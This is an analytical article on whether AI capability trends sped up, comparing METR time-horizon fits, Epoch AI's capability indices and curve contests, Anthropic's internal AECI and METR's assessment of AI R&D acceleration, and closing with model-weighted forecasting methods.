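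*METR Time Horizons*, a post about that revision, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

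The year from November 2025 offers a rough test. Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of about five hours. A year later, the best horizon would have reached about 16 hours if it had doubled every seven months, 35 hours if it had doubled every 4.3 months, and 45 hours if the doubling time had also shrunk from 4.3 to 3.3 months over the year. A 40-hour horizon is strong evidence against the seven-month pace. But it falls between the two faster forecasts, and the error in a single horizon estimate is much larger than the gap between them.

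Forecasters who knew the series well also expected less. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and only a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she already considered these forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### A kink in April 2024

The best-known claim of a break is Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which fitted a kinked line to the highest ECI score reached by each date. The slope rose by about 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI also found a smaller rise in the slope of METR's horizons, of 40 percent in October 2024. It noted that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

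The dates do not match the explanation very closely. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after one kink and a month before the other. The two kinks are also six months apart, with slope ratios of 1.9 and 1.4, whereas a smooth formula linking the two scales would give them the same date and slope ratio. Either at least one of the estimates is well off, or the two scales are too loosely related for this check to work.

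Poor data before the break are a likely reason. In the scores that Epoch AI published with the analysis, only four models set a record between March 2022 and April 2024, compared with ten between May 2024 and November 2025. The early scores are also less precise. GPT-4's score is 125.8, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7, which is more than twice as wide as the range for Gemini 3 Pro, the record-holder at the end of 2025.

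The early records were also very uneven:

| Period | Rise in the best ECI score |
|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 7.2 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.4 |
| April to May 2024 | 5.1 |
| May 2024 to November 2025 | 21.7 |

Searching for the best-fitting kink tends to give a date near the end of a pause like the one after GPT-4. If the pause was a chance gap between major releases, that date reflects release schedules more than a change in how fast the technology was improving. But the faster pace afterwards lasted a year and a half, so chance is a much less convincing explanation for the speed-up than for its timing.

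### Epoch AI's contest of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison that included the smooth curves missing from its earlier analysis, and it judged all of them by their forecasts. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. In the table, y is the measure and t is the time in years since its first observation.

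| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each type |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one kink, chosen by BIC | Constant before and after the kink |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
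| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit by a finite date |

The contest used expanding training windows and mainly scored forecasts up to six months ahead. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

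Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. One version kept only the models that set a record, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series. One carried the latest record forward until the next, and the other drew a straight line between records. The straight line prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four versions.

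Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the smallest errors on the ECI, METR's horizon and mathematics, though several accelerating curves did almost as well on all three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that the speed-up may not show up on WeirdML because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

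If the split is right, the trend broke in both level and slope, and progress has been steady since. The accelerating curves instead imply that progress is still speeding up.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models benefited somewhat from hindsight, because nobody would have proposed it before reasoning models existed. Using it to forecast a future model's score also requires knowing which type the model will be. Until the end of 2024, there were too few reasoning models to estimate their line, so the split could not be tested on the earliest windows. Epoch AI adds that the two types are not cleanly separate, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

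Six months is also a short horizon for this question. The section on when data can tell the two apart gives a four-year example in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four. Six months after that record ends, the kink and the best-fitting parabola differ by only 43 percent, which is about the assumed error of a single measurement. The near-tie between the split and the accelerating curves is therefore to be expected whichever is right.

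None of the eight curves slows down, so the contest could not have detected a plateau. It is also weak evidence about abilities in general. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

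### Four trends that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates, whereas Moss estimated everything together in one Bayesian model. In this model, each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, plus a random term, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Each AI's ability follows a trend over release dates.

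Moss tried four trends. For each, the table gives the average dates when the 50 percent horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95 percent ranges.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept. 2028 (Mar. 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct. 2033) |
| Power law | Jan. 2028 (May 2027 to Jan. 2029) | June 2030 (Dec. 2028 to Jan. 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov. 2027 (Mar. 2027 to Oct. 2028) | Dec. 2029 (July 2028 to Mar. 2032) |
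| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The leave-one-out scores of the four trends differed by at most about 6 points, or about 3 when Moss included older models. A 6-point difference doubles to 12 on the AIC scale, which would be decisive by Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb. But that rule assumes independent data, and an AI's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. All of an AI's attempts at a task have the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, while Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in about 60 percent if the attempts were independent.

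The test is also poorly suited to comparing trends. When a single result is missing, the AI's other results still show how capable it is, so the trend hardly affects the prediction. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the trends are equally good. A more demanding test would remove all the results of the newest AIs and predict their abilities from the trend alone.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from what Moss had assumed before seeing the data, so the data contained almost no information about it. Moss learned more from the power law, which can bend toward either acceleration or slowdown. The estimates indicated acceleration, so within that family of curves the data do not support a slowdown.

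One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full range best. Moss then refitted the trends to all the data and again found that several fit about equally well, but also saw a kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly. Moss did not fit a kinked line because each model takes a long time to run. The reanalysis therefore shows that METR's data cannot distinguish between several smooth trends, but not whether a break would fit better than any of them.

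Much of the exchange was about the 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Moss argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length. METR staff answered that their method already comes closer to averaging over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew that description of it. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which gave recent AIs 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. The statistician suspected that Moss's horizons were lower because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates. The dispute is mostly about the level of the trend, so it matters much more for predicting when AI will reach a given ability than for judging whether progress has sped up.

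### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues argue that growth may already have begun to level off. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. The midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, after which the curve gains fewer minutes each month.

This curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the two typically missed by about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose their curve to minimise these errors, whereas METR's trend minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A five-minute miss is trivial for GPT-5 but larger than GPT-4's whole horizon, so the early years hardly influence their fit.

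Their main model separates basic ability from reasoning:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b and r are S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and r is zero for AI models without reasoning. b reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and r in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

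To explain why successive technologies can look like exponential growth, Ge and colleagues multiply k S-curves with midpoints a fixed time α apart. Between the first and last midpoints, the logarithm of the product is roughly

−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²

where x is time. The slope of this expression is k − x/α, so the growth rate falls steadily towards zero. New technologies of this kind can prolong growth but cannot speed it up, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking doubling time. The fitted model avoids the problem because reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears.

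Later AIs have exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's midpoint with a horizon of 137 minutes, and the reported errors allow the curve to be at most about 20 minutes higher than that. The ceiling is twice the level at the midpoint, so it can be no higher than about five hours. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its uncertainty range, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the ceiling.

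The two-part model lasted longer, but it also appears to have failed. Its growth should have been slowing by November 2026, yet horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling could also fit the new data, so S-curves in general remain possible. Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. But the model allows for new breakthroughs, so its supporters could explain away almost any predicted plateau that failed to appear, and it gives little help in predicting when a plateau will come.

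### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere on the scale

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, and their version was more accurate than METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

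The correction mainly affects AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, just before the supposed break. METR's horizons still track ability well, even where they misstate the human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability directly, a simple rescaling made them match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They think this is because METR's curve uses an AI's results on every task, and the flat stretch is only a small part of the range. The flat stretch therefore does not explain the bend in the chart, and the correction does not imply that ability grew more slowly before the bend, or sped up more after it, than the chart suggests.

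The relationship may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty has another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, horizons will jump when AIs reach it, even if ability improves no faster than before. More fundamentally, METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below half. The horizon would then have to grow superexponentially at some point, even if ability improved steadily. METR adds that there is little data on how sharply the trend would bend.

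### Errors at the top of the scale

The newest AIs are the hardest to measure because none of the 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In a check of its own methods in March, METR showed how much the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on details:

- With all the tasks, the horizon was 12 hours.
- When METR pretended that the AI had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent earlier.
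- Without the tasks whose texts are public, it was 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Errors in the human task times also tend to inflate the highest horizons, because the longest times are often overestimates. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, although any reduction from 0 to 60 percent is plausible.

These errors raise the newest points more than the older ones, which can make a straight line appear to bend upward. A 30 percent overestimate equals about two months of progress at the recent pace, far too little to explain the fall in the doubling time from seven months to four. But the largest gap between the kink and the parabola in the four-year example was 18 percent, so an error of this size could easily change which fits better.

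ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in human times affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and the doubling time could be wrong. This possible bias remains untested.

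METR's update of November 2026 extends the scale with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports, in its full title, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. AIs did much worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

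Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the horizons that Naam infers from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of someone's job. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark forecasts between June and October 2026. That finding is more relevant to the trend, but it covers only four months at one company, and the benchmark figures are converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly.

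### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different data, compared different curves and scored them in different ways.

| Study | Data | Curves | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Horizons from 2019 | Line, exponential, hyperbola | Fit to past horizons | Exponential |
| Epoch AI, kink | Record ECI scores | Line, kink | Fit to past scores | Kink in April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, contest | Four measures, mostly from 2023 | Eight, none of which slows | Forecasts up to six months | Reasoning split on three, line on one |
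| Moss | METR's task results | Four smooth trends | Leave-one-out | Near-tie |
| Ge and colleagues | Horizons from 2019 to late 2025 | S-curves, splines, exponentials | Fit in minutes | S-curve |

The starting date alcan greatly change the estimated doubling time. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months afterwards, with evenly spaced measurements. A straight line fitted to the logarithms from 2019 to March 2025 then gives a doubling time of 6.8 months. Adding nine more months of data lowers it only to 6.4 months, or 195 days, almost exactly METR's figure for its whole record. A fit that starts in the middle of 2024 gives four months and shows no acceleration. Moss's linear trend for the newer data has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so it agrees well with the later part of a kinked line.

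METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the larger set of tasks, because that would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Any series that goes back to 2019 therefore joins results from two sets of tasks, and Moss places the well-known kink roughly where the newer data begin. As we saw earlier, a change of tasks can create a kink, but it cannot be the whole explanation here, because Greenblatt found shorter doubling times in 2024 and 2025 before METR introduced the new tasks.

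The choice of curves to compare matters as much as the data. Epoch AI's first analysis did not include a smoothly accelerating curve, Moss's did not include one with a break, and the contest did not include one with a plateau, so each could not have detected the shape it left out.

The evidence that progress in coding and mathematics sped up during 2024 is strong, since the speedup appears in several measures and the horizons of 2026 were far above the old trend. A break around when reasoning models arrived is a reasonable explanation, and it has the best forecasting record so far. But its lead over the accelerating curves is small, and the records are short. Nguyen and Fithian had data on 26 AIs, whereas separating a kink from a parabola in the four-year example took about 390 measurements.

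## One company's trend: Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI identified the industry-wide speed-up of April 2024 in hindsight. In 2026, a claimed break in Anthropic's progress became public while it was still under way, so outsiders could watch the estimates change as new models came out.

### Two lines through a handful of models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked and AECI scores are not comparable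 with those on the public index.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic took the best score of each of its models and kept only the models that beat all earlier ones. It then fitted one line to the trend before a breakpoint and another to the trend after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

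A simple calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a company sets a new record every two months, and every model except the newest lies exactly on a line that rises 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's slope before Mythos Preview. The newest model departs from that line by 5.8 points, as Mythos Preview did. The late line is fitted to the breakpoint model and every model after it.

| Breakpoint | Models on the late line | Slope ratio | Ratio if the newest score is 3 points lower |
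|---|---|---|---|
| One model back | 2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Two models back | 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Three models back | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Every ratio in the table comes from a single high score, and the ratios cover much the same range as Anthropic's. Errors in the scores affect the slope more when the late line is short. If every score has the same typical error, the slope of a line through two models is about three times as uncertain as the slope of a line through four.

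The newest score, for Mythos Preview, was also the least certain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and gave little information about how far it exceeded them. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. That estimate doesn't account for the choice of which benchmarks to track, which Anthropic called its greatest uncertainty. The company concluded that its trend had bent upward, but said it did not know whether later models would continue the bend.

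### A later model near the old line

Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the trend's error. That put it about one month ahead of the old pace, compared with five months for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so did not set a record. Anthropic's rule therefore excluded it, and the slope ratio did not change.

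The rule makes sense for tracking the best ability available, but here it discarded useful evidence about the shape of the change. Mythos models are larger than Opus models. If Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size, the trend had a one-time jump in level, and Opus 4.7, released afterwards, should have been near the old trend line. If Anthropic had become better at building models in general, Opus 4.7 should have been above that line too.

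Opus 4.7 therefore favours a jump, but less strongly than it first appears to. Doubling a slope of 13.6 points a year adds only 1.1 points a month. If the slope had doubled in February, a model released two months later would have been about 2 points above the old line, and Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it. If the slope had become 4.3 times as steep, that model would have been more than 7 points above the line, so Opus 4.7 is much stronger evidence against the top of Anthropic's range than against a doubling.

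Whether Mythos Preview looks like a break also depends on the comparison group, since it was far ahead of Anthropic's own trend but roughly on the industry's. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months on the AECI, but looked on trend after a conversion to the public index. A commenter replied that the conversion used the same Anthropic scores and only placed them beside models from OpenAI and Google. The converted figure is therefore not an independent measurement.

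### METR's assessment in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had more data points because Anthropic shared the scores of unreleased models. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen people at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

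The confidence interval excludes an unchanged pace. But the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. With models from all developers included, the ratio is 1.4. METR says the gap between 1.4 and Anthropic's 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would inflate its ratio, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

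Readers can't check most of the case. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's own access to internal systems and unreleased models was limited too. The AECI trend is the part of the argument that outsiders can examine, but it isn't necessarily the strongest part.

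### AI research as the cause

AI may now do enough of the research to bring better models sooner, which would be the most consequential explanation for the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

There is plenty of evidence that AI makes Anthropic's staff more productive. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher's effective output has at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

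In April, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff and found that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, with wide variation. But it estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of researchers' output, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in output speeds up progress by about 30 percent.

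This is hard to reconcile with METR's guess. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. On Anthropic's April estimate, that would require researchers to be about 23 times as productive. Either AI became far more helpful between April and October or the April estimate understated how much extra output helps. The evidence that would settle this is probably redacted.

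OpenAI's figures partly support the sceptics. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites a report in which OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July and changed far more code, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If experiments limit progress, writing more code may not help much. However, the count doesn't measure whether the experiments got better, and Anthropic may use its models differently.

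The timing also makes AI's help with research a poor explanation for how the speed-up began, though a better one for why it has continued. The faster trend begins in October 2025, but Anthropic's staff did not have Mythos Preview until late February 2026. The people behind the advances in Mythos Preview told Anthropic that the weaker models they had at the time had not helped significantly. METR also thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

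### A late reasoning-model speed-up

Anthropic may have reached a stage that OpenAI reached a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separates the public index by company and finds that the 2024 break came mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's trend was about straight before and after its break.

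On this account, both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning, and nobody attributed the earlier one to AI research because AI agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic sped up once, overtook OpenAI and now sets most of the records, but the industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice.

One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report also favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted. METR's lower ratio for all developers fits this account too. If OpenAI had already sped up before most of the baseline period, its models would show less change after October 2025.

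The dates fit the theory less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The theory works only if Anthropic scaled up the method much later than it adopted it, which is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. The theory also fits the start of the speed-up better than it fits METR's view of what has sustained the speed-up.

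The catch-up theory predicts that a company that is catching up will speed up once and then hold a steady pace. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 on the public index, 5 points above the previous record and higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models implied. If later records keep rising further above that trend, they will be evidence against the theory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, rightly caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

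### A jump with a milder change of slope

An upward jump in level steepens any single line fitted across it. For example, a year of evenly spaced scores could follow the old slope of 13.6 points a year, with a jump of 5.8 points after about five months, roughly when Mythos Preview appeared. A straight line fitted to those scores would be 1.6 times as steep as the old trend, even though growth was the same before and after the jump. That ratio is within METR's confidence interval.

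dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. Anyone who accepts the jump should therefore expect less future progress than METR's ratio suggests, since a larger family of models provides its advantage once.

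A jump alone no longer fits the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but finds that the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that METR's data refute a jump without a change in slope.

Later Opus models also weaken the evidence from Opus 4.7. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's recent trend rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. Opus 5.5 is close to the Mythos line, and the two lines would soon cross, so one of the slopes has to change. Perhaps Anthropic used Mythos to train the smaller models, which then caught up. In that case, Opus 4.7 would have come out too early to benefit, and its position near the old line would be weak evidence about the months that followed.

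### Ever steeper lines

dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. On the AECI, a series of ever steeper lines amounts to superexponential growth in time horizons. The estimates have indeed crept upward. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, through roughly 1.7 in a Haiku system card to METR's 1.9.

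Smooth acceleration would make the estimates rise, but only slightly. Suppose the pace has climbed steadily since March 2024, and METR's method gives a ratio of 1.9 in October 2026. The same method with the same break date would have given 1.7 in April 2026 and would give 2.1 in April 2027. After a true kink, the ratio would stay at 1.9 apart from errors. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show that difference yet. The published estimates also used different sets of models, so part of their rise may come from adding internal models.

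### Noise

Because the error bars are wide, dprkay also considers that the true scores may follow a single straight line. Reasonable changes to the analysis can move the ratio nearly to 1, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its best models already get most of the answers right. The index could also tend towards straight lines whatever the underlying ability does, because people design benchmarks in response to current models and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

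Noise is a weak explanation for the whole speed-up. METR's interval excludes 1, the internal models continue the rise after Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 was also above trend on the public index, which uses fewer private tests. Noise is a much stronger reason to distrust the exact ratio and to avoid choosing between a kink and a gradual bend.

### December's figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published a further check, the company's pretraining loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI had released its own curve a month earlier. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the loss measures how poorly it predicts that text, so lower is better. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

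Loss is useful here because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If Anthropic's speed-up came from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist proposes, the AECI should bend in late 2025 without a matching bend in the loss. A simultaneous bend in both would point to larger pretraining runs or better pretraining methods. Loss can't show how much AI contributed to the speed-up, though, because AI could help with either stage. A commenter on Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, infers from the new chart that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If so, Mythos 5's gains over Mythos Preview came from later training, which loss doesn't measure.

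In the article, Lifland also reports a new capability score, an AECI of 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. The gap of 6.9 points is about three months of progress at METR's recent slope of 29 points a year, or five and a half months at the earlier slope. One commenter puts the usual delay between internal and public models at two to three months, which fits the faster slope better. Another found that continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would give a score of 185 by mid-November, so the internal model is close to the recent trend.

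That agreement depends on the scale staying the same. In Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, scores 177.12, 2.3 points lower than the December figure. The commenter who noticed this suspects that the weighting of the tests changed. A 2.3-point difference is too small to matter in ranking models, but it could account for all of the apparent acceleration between September and November. The commenter calculates that Anthropic's best internal score rose by 4.5 points in those two months, or about 27 points a year. If the November score is on a scale that runs 2.3 points higher than September's, the true rise was 2.2 points, or 13 a year, which is Anthropic's old pace.

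### Twice the pace of which period

The size of the ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that compresses two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. One reason was that the company attributed the gains to human research. METR's central figures give a ratio of 1.8 when counting only AI's contribution and about 2 when counting all progress.

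By summer the estimated speed-up was even closer to twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

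On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones. This is a sensible way to apply such a rule, because the AECI data cannot distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, and waiting until they can could delay an announcement for a long time.

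Any such ratio also depends on its baseline. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. For the industry as a whole, the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A further speed-up by a factor of 1.4 would raise the pace on the public index from 15 points a year to 21, which is well short of double the 2024–2025 rate but 2.6 times the rate before April 2024. The baseline may matter less for Anthropic alone, if nostalgebraist is right that the company's trend did not change in 2024.

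A baseline that moves forward each year would be worse than a fixed one. If progress sped up by 40 percent every year, comparing each year with the previous one would always give a ratio of 1.4, which is below the threshold, even though the pace would be 2.7 times the original after three years. Measured against a fixed baseline, the pace would reach double early in the third year.

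## Forecasting when the shape is undecided

A forecaster who cannot choose between curves still has to give a number. It is better to give every plausible curve a weight than to use only the narrow winner of a comparison, because the runner-up may be almost as likely to be right and have a very different forecast. The forecaster can then look outside the series for reasons to change the weights.

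### Weighted forecasts

Akaike weights are the exp(−Δ/2) weights described earlier, with Δ as a difference in AIC. Suppose the break has the best AIC on noisy measurements of the invented series, with smooth acceleration 1 point behind and the S-curve 3 points behind. The three exponentials are 1, 0.607 and 0.223. Dividing each by their sum, 1.830, gives the weights.

| Curve | AIC difference | Weight | Forecast, year 50 | Forecast, year 60 |
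|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 0 | 55% | 25,600 | 102,400 |
| Smooth acceleration | 1 | 33% | 38,800 | 310,000 |
| S-curve | 3 | 12% | 15,400 | 23,600 |
| Weighted average | | | 28,700 | 162,000 |

The average for year 60 is a poor summary because none of the curves comes near it. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from the smooth curve, which has only a third of the weight. If the mix included a hyperbola that reached its end date by then, the average would be infinite no matter how small its weight was. The weighted median, 102,400, is more stable, but the full list of forecasts and weights is more useful than either.

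Akaike weights also depend on how many similar curves the researcher includes. Adding a near-copy of the smooth curve, such as a double exponential with the same AIC, raises the combined weight of smooth acceleration from 33 to 50 percent without any new evidence.

Stacking largely avoids this problem by scoring the mixture itself. It chooses weights w that are not negative, add up to 1 and maximise

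Σ ln(w₁·p₁(yᵢ) + w₂·p₂(yᵢ) + …)

where p₁(yᵢ) is the probability density that the first model gave to measurement i before seeing it. A near-copy adds almost nothing to the mixture, so it takes weight mainly from its twin. Stacking is also slower to discard a model that is sometimes right. Suppose a kink gives a density of 2 to seven of ten new measurements and 0.5 to the other three, while a smooth curve does the reverse. Weights based on total log scores would favour the kink by 256 to 1, but stacking gives it 83 percent.

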